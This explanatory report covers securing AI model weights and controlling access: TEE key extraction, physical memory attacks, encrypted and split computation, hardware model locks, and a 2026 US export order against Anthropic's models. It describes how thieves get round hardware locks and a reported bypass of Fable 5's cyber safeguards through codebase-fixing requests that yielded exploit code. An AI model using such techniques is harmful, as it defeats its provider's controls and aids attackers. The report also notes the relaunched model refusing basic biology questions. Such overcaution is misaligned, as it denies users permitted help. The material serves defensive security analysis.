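No one has published a theft of the GPU key, but that is only weak evidence that the key is safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's design, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Outsiders have had less opportunity to find flaws in it than in Intel's and AMD's processors.

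### Why a leaked signing key is worse than a stolen model

A thief with the signing key of an approved chip can forge an attestation for any software that a policy approves, and the key-release service will then send the thief the data key. This works at every service that trusts the chip, whichever provider runs it, and will work for future models too, so stealing a signing key can expose more models than copying one set of weights. The thief can also use forged attestations to deceive users who check them before sending private prompts.

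The attacker still needs the encrypted file and a connection to the service. Beyond that, the risk depends on whether the provider has bound the model to a type of chip or to particular devices. If the policy accepts any genuine chip of the right type, the attacker can buy one, take as long as necessary to extract its key, and use the key to impersonate the bank's server. The model is then only as safe as the least protected chip of that type anywhere. The attacker must gain access to one of eight particular chips if the policy lists only those.

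### A secret that updates cannot replace

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a firmware update would repair a leak. Each version of the firmware gets its own secret, or seed, and the chip computes the seed of an older version by hashing that of the next newer one. In simplified form, for versions numbered 0 to 255:

s(255) = root seed, and s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

An attacker who breaks version 10 of the firmware can hash its key to get the keys of versions 9, 8 and so on, but can't reverse the hash to get the key of version 11. A provider can protect itself from this attacker by requiring version 11.

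Shen and Qin extracted the root seed, from which all the other seeds are derived, so they can forge an attestation for any firmware version, however new. The attack requires control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the board. A server's administrator can often replace it through a remote management interface. The experiments used EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and do not show that later generations have the same flaw.

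AMD published a security brief on MilanLaunchy, the stage that lets an attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor. It said that BadFuse, the stage that extracts the seed, required no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD introduced versioned keys precisely so that a flaw in old firmware could not compromise newer firmware, and its 2021 fix for the original flaw relied on them. Shen and Qin propose changes to the chip's design, but these cannot help processors already in use, so the cautious course is to remove Milan from the list of approved chips.

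Most software attacks on TEEs are easier to recover from. CacheWarp and StackWarp, for example, let a malicious host interfere with programs inside AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD issued updates with higher version numbers, so a provider can refuse to release a key to any machine that lacks them.

### Leaks that leave the keys alone

Attackers can also learn secrets through a side channel, such as the time a computation takes or the pattern of its memory accesses. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of TEE failures lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that Shen and Qin cite, recovered neural network inputs in a similar way. AMD has since added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but a device on the memory connection can still see it.

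It is much less clear how much a large language model leaks while it generates text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing, lists this as one of six open research problems. The problem concerns users' prompts as much as the model's weights.

Another weakness in the premise about measured software is that the measurement may not cover everything that affects the software. Takekoshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that a malicious host could insert code into a protected virtual machine through configuration tables that the start-up measurement leaves out. On NVIDIA's B300 systems, the gap concerns the connections between GPUs, which several customers may share. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify the state of the CPU and GPUs, but not yet the program that manages those connections or the tables that route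 the data. NVIDIA encrypts the connections, which should limit the harm.

Even with a perfect measurement, users could still collect a model's answers and use them to imitate it. Better chips also would not stop an administrator of the key-release service from editing its policy.

### What the chip makers promised

Intel responded that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection it had described in 2021. Its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against that person altering or replaying data. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a recognised vulnerability. It recommended an integrity mode on its newer processors, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM that alter memory. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement after the DDR5 attack. AMD also considers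 physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Intel and AMD have consistently excluded attackers with physical access from their threat models, and a careful buyer could have read this in advance. But Schneier on Security objects that physical access is the very threat that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. The objection is strongest when a provider places sealed weights on a customer's premises, because the customer has physical access and is the one the provider wants to keep out. It is weaker for a company that rents protected machines in a distant data centre and mainly fears hackers.

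Companies that sell services built on these chips have not always mentioned the exclusion. An Ars Technica article republished by Wombatech (2025) reports that Microsoft's marketing discusses TEE protections without mentioning it, and that Meta describes them as effective against anyone "with physical access to the hardware". The article also quotes Anthropic as saying that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". The criticism of Anthropic seems unfair, because in the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic the phrase gives a requirement set by RAND, not a description of a product.

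*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, defines five security levels, of which the top two, levels 4 and 5, cover attackers up to the most capable nation-states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these two levels when it is available. RAND's requirements for it include a key that never leaves the TEE, protection against physical attacks, and code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed.

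Intel and AMD say that their server TEEs do not resist physical attacks. A provider that wants to reach level 4 with these chips has to protect them from such attacks by other means.

### Guards, enclosures, lists and revocation

A fix from the chip makers is some way off. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Future chips could return to varying their encryption at every write, but nobody has yet shown how to do this with low overhead for a terabyte of memory.

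Physical security works today. *TEE Anchor* points out that the attacker has to install a device on the machine itself, so a tightly guarded data centre is much harder to attack. But the guards protect the provider only if they don't answer to the attacker.

Tamper-evident enclosures help where the provider can inspect the machine. A broken seal proves that somebody opened the case, which supports a lawsuit and may deter an employee, but by then the weights may be gone. An enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it would be more useful. Makers of small key-storage devices already build these, but a server with eight GPUs would be harder to enclose because the GPUs need heavy cooling and regular repairs.

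The worst consequence of a leaked key is that a chip in an attacker's workshop can impersonate one in a bank. A list of known machines addresses this. Intel suggests that platform owners use certificates to identify the machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to verify that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. Several blockchain services that had let strangers join with any machine that passed attestation are now adopting checks of this kind. The provider then has to trust an organisation as well as a chip, which somewhat defeats the original purpose of the TEE. A list also doesn't protect against the owner of a listed machine.

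A stolen key produces the same signatures as before, so revocation depends on somebody noticing the theft. Since Intel does not treat these attacks as vulnerabilities in its product, a provider can't count on Intel's status reports to warn it. Even prompt revocation only prevents further releases, and a thief who has already decrypted the weights keeps them.

### Three holders of the same machine

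A large cloud company with guarded data centers is the easiest case. An outsider would need help from someone with physical access to the server and someone who controls its operating system, and the company can give those jobs to different people. Sealed weights are a substantial obstacle to remote hackers and curious administrators, provided that the policy lists the company's own machines and excludes processors like Milan. The company itself could still attack the hardware physically. The main deterrent is the business it would lose if customers found out, so the provider has to trust the company's honesty.

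The bank with a server in its own basement has the machine, control of its software, privacy and time, which is everything the attack requires. Most banks would not risk a lawsuit and the loss of their licence by copying a model, and the seal means that copying takes a deliberate act with special equipment instead of a simple command. An employee who plans to sell the weights, or a start-up close to bankruptcy, might take the risk. A provider could reasonably accept this danger if the theft would only cost it money, but the danger would be much harder to justify if the model could help somebody build a weapon.

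None of the available remedies works against a hostile state that holds the machine. The guards work for the state, the state has the listed machine, and its courts will not hear the provider's complaint. The fall in the equipment's price makes no difference, because a state could already afford $170,000. A provider should assume that such a state will eventually read any weights on a server within its reach, including one it seizes from a bank or a cloud company.

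This is also a problem for the Future of Life Institute's proposal that the United States lease a model to an ally. The prototype relies on Intel SGX, which all three physical attacks broke on Intel's servers. An ally's intelligence service could extract the weights in the same way and then run the model without the program that counts its queries.

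## Computing with encrypted, divided or locked models

A TEE must decrypt the weights to use them, so anyone who breaks into it can read them. Several other methods don't rely on a sealed area of a chip. With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on a query that it cannot read. With multiparty computation, several organisations each hold a piece of the data and compute the answer together. Some researchers have altered the model itself so that a stolen copy works badly without the right chip or the owner's permission. The most developed of these methods protect the user's query but do little to restrict who may use a model.

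### Arithmetic on numbers the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption turns numbers into ciphertexts that a server can add and multiply without having the key. A toy version shows how. The user chooses a secret key, here 1,001, and encrypts a digit m as

c = m + 10r + 1001q

where r and q are random numbers that the user picks afresh each time. To decrypt c, the user divides it by 1,001, takes the remainder and reads its last digit.

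Suppose that the user's data are the digits 3 and 1, and that the model has two weights, 2 and 3. The answer should be 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9. With r = 2 and q = 7, the 3 becomes 7,030. With r = 4 and q = 5, the 1 becomes 5,046. The server multiplies the ciphertexts by its weights and adds the results:

2 × 7,030 + 3 × 5,046 = 29,198

The user divides 29,198 by 1,001, gets a remainder of 169 and reads the answer, 9. The server never saw the 3, the 1 or the 9. Anyone could crack numbers this small, so real schemes use far larger ones.

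The random part of a ciphertext grows with every operation. The two ciphertexts above have remainders of 23 and 41. If the server multiplies them, the remainder becomes 943 and the user correctly reads 3. If the server multiplies the result by the first ciphertext again, the remainder should be 21,689, but this is more than 1,001, so the user gets 668 and reads 8 instead of the correct answer, 3 × 1 × 3 = 9.

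Practical schemes also allow only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a slow step called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, get 13 successive multiplications from each bootstrap, and each bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on one NVIDIA H100.

A language model also uses functions that are not sums or products, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The server has to replace them with polynomials that are accurate only over a limited range of inputs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its ranges on measurements of the model running on ordinary text. It adds safety margins because some inputs may fall outside the measured ranges, but an unusual prompt could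 still get a worse answer than it would without encryption.

### The provider can still refuse

In the usual design for homomorphic encryption, the user holds the key and the server holds the weights in readable form. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cerium* that the user then doesn't have to trust the server's hardware or software to keep the query secret. Anyone who taps the server's memory will find the query and the answer only as ciphertexts. The provider can't read the query, but it still controls the weights, knows which account sent the query and roughly how long it is, and can decline to process it.

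The method does not help a provider that wants to put its model on a bank's machine, because whoever runs the server can copy the weights. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. The user also has no proof that the server ran the promised model. A provider could save money by running a smaller one, and Jayashankar and colleagues exclude such dishonest servers from the scope of their design.

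In principle, a provider could reverse the roles by encrypting the weights under its own key and giving the encrypted weights to the bank. The bank would compute an encrypted answer and ask the provider to decrypt it, so every query would need the provider's consent. After the model's first layer, however, the bank would have to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted intermediate results, which takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

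The bank would want to hide the answer from the provider, for instance by adding a random number before decryption and subtracting it afterwards. But the bank could disguise the encrypted weights in the same way and get the provider to decrypt them, so the provider would need proof that each ciphertext was the answer to a query.

### What encrypted inference costs

Jayashankar and colleagues built Cerium, software that spreads encrypted inference over several GPUs. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of how to divide the work between GPUs. Both groups, like Fan and colleagues, tested Llama-3-8B, an openly published model with eight billion weights. Kanpak and Unat ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, and also used it to generate text.

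| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, process a 128-token prompt | 1 B200 | 241 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Same | 8 B200s | 43 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Same | 8 H100s | 62 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Same | 1 H100 | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Same, with two extra public tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Same, with two extra public tokens | 8 H100s | 25.3 s |
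| You and colleagues | Same, with two extra public tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, process the prompt | 1 H100 | 4,630 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, generate each later token | 1 H100 | 544 s |

Jayashankar and colleagues ran the Llama prompt without encryption in 0.02 seconds on one B200, so encryption made the job about 12,000 times slower on the same chip. Memory is also a problem, because the weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 112 terabytes in the form that encrypted arithmetic requires. Cerium compresses them to just under one terabyte, about as much as a model with a trillion weights needs without encryption.

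Computing time is falling quickly. Nexus, an earlier system, would have needed an estimated 13,271 seconds for a prompt of this length on four A100s, an older GPU. Cerium took 155 seconds, also on four A100s. You et al. were faster still, mainly because they used a different encrypted version of the model, which they rebuilt from the published description of a system called Sylph. When they ran Cerium's version on eight H100s, their software was only 1.10 times as fast as Cerium. They report that Sylph's own software takes 20 seconds on several GPUs. This suggests that better mathematics has recently helped more than better hardware scheduling.

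The Llama times cover only the prompt and at most the first token of the answer. To continue the answer, the model has to process each token it generates before generating the next. In Kanpak and Unat's method, the server does this without learning which token was generated, by processing every entry in the vocabulary at each step. At 544 seconds per token, twenty more tokens take about three hours.

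The user could instead decrypt each result, choose the token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat found that this saves the server only 2.2 per cent of its time and keeps the user online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens. They project that Llama-3-8B would need 0.44 hours per token for bootstrapping alone, with a short context of 32 tokens, but they did not run that model from start to finish.

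In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues dismissed homomorphic encryption as impractical for language models. Newer results show it can work for a small model with a short output. Jayashankar and colleagues' system classified a 128-token text with BERT-Base, a small language model, in 8.8 seconds on eight B200s, and matched the model's unencrypted accuracy on a standard test. They suggest jobs where a delay of tens of seconds hardly matters, such as assessing genetic risk or picking out relevant documents in a lawsuit. An encrypted chatbot is still a long way off, and most customers who want private answers will find a TEE much cheaper, if they can accept its weaknesses.

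### Splitting a model between organisations

Multiparty computation divides numbers into shares. Suppose two companies want to split a weight of 5, using arithmetic in which only the last two digits count. One company gets a random number, 83, and the other gets 22. The shares add up to 105, whose last two digits are 05, but neither share alone gives any information about the weight.

To multiply the weight by 3, each company multiplies its own share. The first gets 249, or 49, and the second gets 66. These add up to 115, or 15, which is the right answer. The companies don't have to exchange anything, because both know the 3.

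They do have to communicate when they multiply two secrets, such as a hidden weight w and a hidden input x. The standard trick uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Somebody prepares shares of all three in advance, so that neither company knows any of them in full. The companies then reveal the differences d = w − a and e = x − b, which look random, and use

w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

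Each company can calculate its share of the right-hand side from what it already holds. Every multiplication of two secrets uses up a fresh set of random numbers. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) identifies this kind of multiplication as the main communication bottleneck.

Whether the method restricts access depends on what the companies divide. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) divides the user's query between two servers and normally treats the weights as public. Neither server can read the query, but nobody controls use of the model, because anyone can run it elsewhere. If the companies also divide the weights, both must take part to answer a query, so either can block it by refusing. A provider could use this to make itself unable to run a dangerous model without a partner's consent.

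The protection lasts only while the companies stay independent. If they pool their shares, for example after a merger or under a court order that binds both, they can rebuild the weights without any outsider seeing. FuseFSS also assumes a trusted dealer who prepares the random numbers. The dealer has to be independent too, because one who secretly helps a server could reveal the query to it.

Speed depends heavily on the network as well as the chips. Jayashankar and colleagues cite a time of 91 seconds for BOLT, which combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption, to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base over a local network. Their own time is 8.8 seconds, but they used eight recent GPUs. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches using the same underlying software and found that their combination of the two methods was 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as homomorphic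 encryption alone. This comparison is fairer, but the result might differ for a user whose servers are far apart.

Other improvements have been more modest. Ma and colleagues ran inference 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, the leading system of its type, with 9 to 16 per cent less communication. Their tests, like those of Zhu and colleagues, used BERT and GPT-style models, which are far smaller than current commercial ones. Fan and colleagues mention that another system, PUMA, has handled LLaMA-7B, which is still much smaller than frontier models.

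Many of the largest models contain groups of weights called experts and use only a few of them for each token, which saves a great deal of computation. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SecMoE* that the choice of expert can reveal something about the user's text to the server. Their two-party design hides this choice while computing only the selected part. With it, they made the model 63 times larger while running time increased by a factor of 15.2.

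### Dividing the key

A provider can divide the key that decrypts the weights instead of dividing the whole computation. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key among n holders so that any t of them together can recover it but fewer cannot.

Suppose that the key is 7 and the provider wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. The provider chooses a line that starts at 7,

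f(x) = 7 + 3x

and calculates modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The first holder gets f(1) = 10. The second gets f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and the third gets f(3) = 16, which becomes 5. The provider then destroys its own copies of the key and the line.

If the first two holders compare shares, they can calculate that the line changes by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives the key, 7. The first and third holders would also get 7. But the first holder alone has one point, and lines through that point can start at any number from 0 to 10, so one share gives no information about the key. For a higher threshold t, the provider uses a polynomial of degree t − 1 instead of a line.

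It takes n − t + 1 refusals to block use, because that leaves only t − 1 willing holders. In the example, two of the three holders would have to refuse. If all three had to agree, one refusal would block use, but so would losing one share.

Whoever combines the shares learns the key and could keep it, then use it even if the other holders refused. The holders can avoid this by using their shares without combining them. In the example, the key is 7, which equals 2 × 10 − 2 modulo 11, and the shares are 10 and 2. If decryption meant multiplying 4 by the key, the first holder would send 4 × 10, which is 7 modulo 11, and the second would send 4 × 2 = 8. Combining these results gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, the same as 4 × 7 modulo 11, without anyone seeing the key. In this toy version anyone could divide the results by 4 to find the shares, so real schemes use operations that are much harder to reverse.

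### Consent once or at every query

With sealed weights, the holders could consent when the model starts and then go offline. This adds little overhead, but a holder who later discovers the customer misusing the model can only help prevent it from being started again.

If every query needs the holders' consent, the holders have to take part in each answer. They could split the weights among themselves and run the model with multiparty computation, or keep the weights encrypted and jointly decrypt each result. With joint decryption, the customer could submit disguised weights for decryption, as described earlier. A TEE could instead require fresh signatures from t holders before each query. This would add very little overhead, but anyone who broke the TEE could bypass the signature check.

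People cannot approve millions of queries by hand, so the holders would have to let software do it. The software could limit the number of queries or block an account, but it could not check the content of encrypted queries. Requiring the holders' consent for every query is therefore more useful for stopping a customer quickly than for catching a harmful request.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists threshold and multiparty computation among the tools that could secure and mediate the use of AI. It also reports that decentralised governance has had no real adoption in mainstream AI so far. The mathematics of splitting a key among several holders is old and reliable, and most of the difficulty is in choosing holders who will stay independent.

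### Models that work only on the right chip

A less demanding approach is to make a stolen model inconvenient to use. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested "soft" locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware, and "hard" locks, which are meant to make it useless there.

One soft lock exploits the fact that some chips run faster when many of the weights are zero. Clifford and colleagues trained models to work at one level of zeros, p₁, and to fail at another, p₂. In simplified form, training minimises

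error at p₁ + λ × (ε − error at p₂)²

where ε is a high target for the error and λ sets how much the lock matters. An image classifier called ResNet18 kept its 93 per cent accuracy in permitted use but fell to 10 per cent when half of its weights were set to zero. With ten categories of image, that is no better than guessing.

The lock didn't work in every case. When Clifford and colleagues tried to tie ResNet18 to one of two 8-bit number formats, they mostly damaged the model for its rightful users. Its accuracy in the permitted format dropped by 41 percentage points, to 47 per cent, and was only 6 points lower in the forbidden format.

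Thieves also have several ways round a soft lock. About five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy of image models locked at the 50 per cent level, although models locked at lower levels did not fully recover. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes helped a good deal. A thief can also imitate the missing chip feature in software, which roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a small language model. That slowdown probably wouldn't deter someone who has avoided the cost of training a model.

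Hard locks encrypt the weights with a key derived from the chip. One version counts how many clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The count has five hexadecimal digits, so there are at most 1,048,576 possible keys, and a computer can try them all. Clifford and colleagues slow this search by making wrong keys also produce plausible-looking weights, so the attacker has to test each candidate model to see whether it works. But if each test took one second, a single GPU would still finish in about twelve days.

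The attacker may not need to guess, because anyone with a chip from the right family can measure the count. It is the same for an RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000, two different NVIDIA products, so it identifies a family of chips rather than a particular chip. A second version uses tiny rounding errors, which also change with the software version, so a routine update could lock out a legitimate customer.

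The strongest version uses the pattern that memory cells form when a GPU is switched on. Small differences in manufacturing make this pattern hard to copy, and Clifford and colleagues consider guessing it infeasible. The pattern could bind a model to one device without a separate key server. However, the design assumes attackers have no physical access to the approved hardware, so it protects the model from someone who steals the file from the bank but not from the bank itself.

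Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locks provides security on its own. The locks also do not hide queries or limit who may use the approved machine. They make the most sense as an extra, low-overhead obstacle behind ordinary encryption.

### Open models that need the owner's permission

The more ambitious goal of *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) is to let anyone download a model and run it locally, but get good answers only with the owner's permission for each query. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal.

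In the ideal version, the user doesn't send the query x to the owner. The user sends h(x), a fingerprint that can be designed to keep the query hidden, and the owner uses a secret key k to issue a permission

p = σ(h(x), k)

The model answers x normally if it also receives the permission p, and poorly otherwise. Each permission works for only one input, so the owner would control how often each customer uses the model without reading the queries or running the computation.

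Putting a signature check in front of the model fails because the user has the whole program and can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it would be as hard as training the model again.

This has been proved possible in theory if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the model. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. No known method is nearly fast enough for a large language model, so the proof has not led to a usable product.

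Another of their theorems limits what even a perfect lock could achieve. A user with enough permitted answers can train an imitation that needs no permission. Under the theorem's assumptions, the number of answers that is enough grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error that the imitator will accept, and δ is the chance of failure. Halving the acceptable error therefore quadruples the number. The theorem supports a cap on each customer's queries, but it doesn't tell an owner where to set it. For a model with billions of weights, d is enormous, while a real imitator may want to copy only one narrow skill.

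OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, lets a model's owner detect and penalise unauthorised use but does not prevent it. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to certain unusual inputs. If a company offers the model without paying, the owner can send it one of these inputs, recognise the response, and claim money that the company deposited in advance. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" and report that it adds negligible computation.

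Next-day security may deter a business that has left a deposit and sells answers to the public, but it does nothing about a thief who has left no deposit or a criminal who uses the model in private and never answers the owner's test questions. Further training might also remove the secret responses, and Cheng and colleagues list robustness to such training as an open problem. They expect the full version of OML to take years of research.

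### Programs that work only once

The strictest limit on queries comes from *One-Time Programs*, a 2008 paper by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum. A one-time program gives the answer for a single input of the user's choice and then becomes useless. Software alone can't do this, because the user could copy the program before running it.

The design therefore needs simple hardware called one-time memories. Each memory holds two secret keys, one for the digit 0 and one for the digit 1. When the user requests one key, the memory outputs it and erases the other. The user gets one memory for each binary digit of the input, along with a scrambled version of the program that can be run with exactly one key from each memory. The user can therefore run the program on only one input, which can be any input they choose.

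To allow a hundred queries, the owner supplies a hundred sets of memories and a hundred separately scrambled programs. The owner doesn't have to be online, never sees the queries and cannot withdraw permission later. The hardware's task is much simpler than in Mithril's design, which runs a query counter inside a TEE. But an attacker who can read both keys from the memories can run the program as often as they like.

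A language model would need an impractical number of one-time memories. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits. A single 128-token prompt would use up 2,176 one-time memories, and the owner would have to scramble the model's billions of multiplications again for the next prompt.

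## Deciding which people and organisations may ask

A query counter or a one-time program limits how often someone can use a model, but neither checks who that person is. A provider that wants to admit some people and refuse others must handle authentication, eligibility and delegation separately.

Authentication establishes who is asking, usually with a password or a secret key. Eligibility is whether that person or organisation meets the conditions for using the model, such as being an adult or working for an approved hospital. When a program sends the query, the provider also needs to know about delegation, meaning whom the program is acting for and whether they gave it permission.

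A bank employee can log in correctly and still be ineligible to use the model. Even an eligible user may have no right to a particular output, according to *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), one inventor's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. For instance, a provider may let a customer read a model's answers but not the probabilities behind each word, because the probabilities make the model easier to copy.

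In June 2026, Anthropic could authenticate its customers but could not tell which were foreign nationals. The US government had just made nationality the condition for using Anthropic's two newest models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is meant to help the partners defend computer systems.

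Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department. The company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It switched both models off for everyone, and later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

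The government used export law, which can apply to people who never leave the country. According to the law firm Steptoe, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To keep the models running for foreign users, Anthropic would have needed licences covering every one of those users.

It is doubtful that answering a query is an export. Under three advisory opinions that the Commerce Department published between 2009 and 2014, remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*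 points out that a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The department could reply that a user can train a copy of the model on its answers. But the department's rules exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The legal case against the order seems strong, but Anthropic had to comply on the first evening, before any court could consider it.

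The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited slightly longer, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

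### The disputed bypass

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

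Anthropic added in its account of 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

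If these tests are accurate, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the tests don't show how much further someone could have taken the method, and Anthropic ran them on its own product while trying to get the order lifted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders would need to see that evaluation to judge whether the danger justified the order.

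Opinion did not divide neatly by party or profession. Steptoe quotes Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreeing with the Republican administration. It also quotes an open letter in which security specialists complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained after the relaunch that Fable 5 now refused basic questions about biology.

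### What Anthropic would have needed

To block only the people and companies the order excluded, Anthropic first had to know who they were. According to Harvard Law Review, a foreign national under the export rules is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Companies incorporated elsewhere also count as foreign nationals. A Canadian engineer with US permanent residence would therefore have been eligible for access, but a colleague on a temporary work visa would not.

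A provider can't tell these two engineers apart by internet address, since they may share an office. Location may have mattered too, since the letter also covered sending the model outside the United States. It is unclear whether an American on holiday in Paris could have used Fable 5.

Anthropic already checked some users' identities. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the verification company Persona collects a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. But as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out, a driver's licence in most states does not show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get one. A French passport proves that its holder is French, but not whether they are also a permanent resident of the United States. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents as well.

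Anthropic also had no time to collect the documents. It describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no company could check that many documents in 90 minutes. Anthropic could have complied selectively only for people whose status somebody had already verified, by suspending everyone, readmitting those people at once and letting others apply.

American employers could have done much of this work. They already check whether new staff may work in the country, so they could have recorded each employee's status and vouched for it to Anthropic. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that controlling logins would not be enough. A company may have built the model into an internal tool, a sales platform or an automated program that foreign staff use without logging in to Claude. The company would have to send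 the user's status with every request, or block ineligible staff from all of those tools.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided the need to check users' nationality by listing the organisations allowed access and explicitly including their foreign employees. A provider can enforce such a list with ordinary business accounts, but it has to trust each organisation to decide who uses its account.

### Proving one attribute and nothing else

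A provider can check a person's nationality without learning their name. Anthropic already uses a simple version of this for age, in which it receives only a pass or a fail and never sees the ID or image, according to *Age assurance on Claude*. But if the company that checks the document also knows which account the result is for, that company and the provider could compare records and identify the user.

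Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s, prevent this. An issuer, such as a passport office, keeps a secret signing key that it uses for only one attribute, for instance "citizen or permanent resident", so a valid signature shows that the issuer checked that somebody had that attribute.

In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

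1. The user picks a random token, 5, and a random mask, 2. She hides the token by multiplying it by the cube of the mask: 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33.
2. She shows the issuer her passport and sends it the 7. The issuer checks the passport and signs: 7⁷ = 823,543, which is 28 modulo 33.
3. She removes the mask by dividing: 28 / 2 = 14. This is the issuer's signature on her original token.
4. She sends the provider the token, 5, and the signature, 14. The provider calculates 14³ = 2,744, which is 5 modulo 33. This matches the token, so the provider accepts it.

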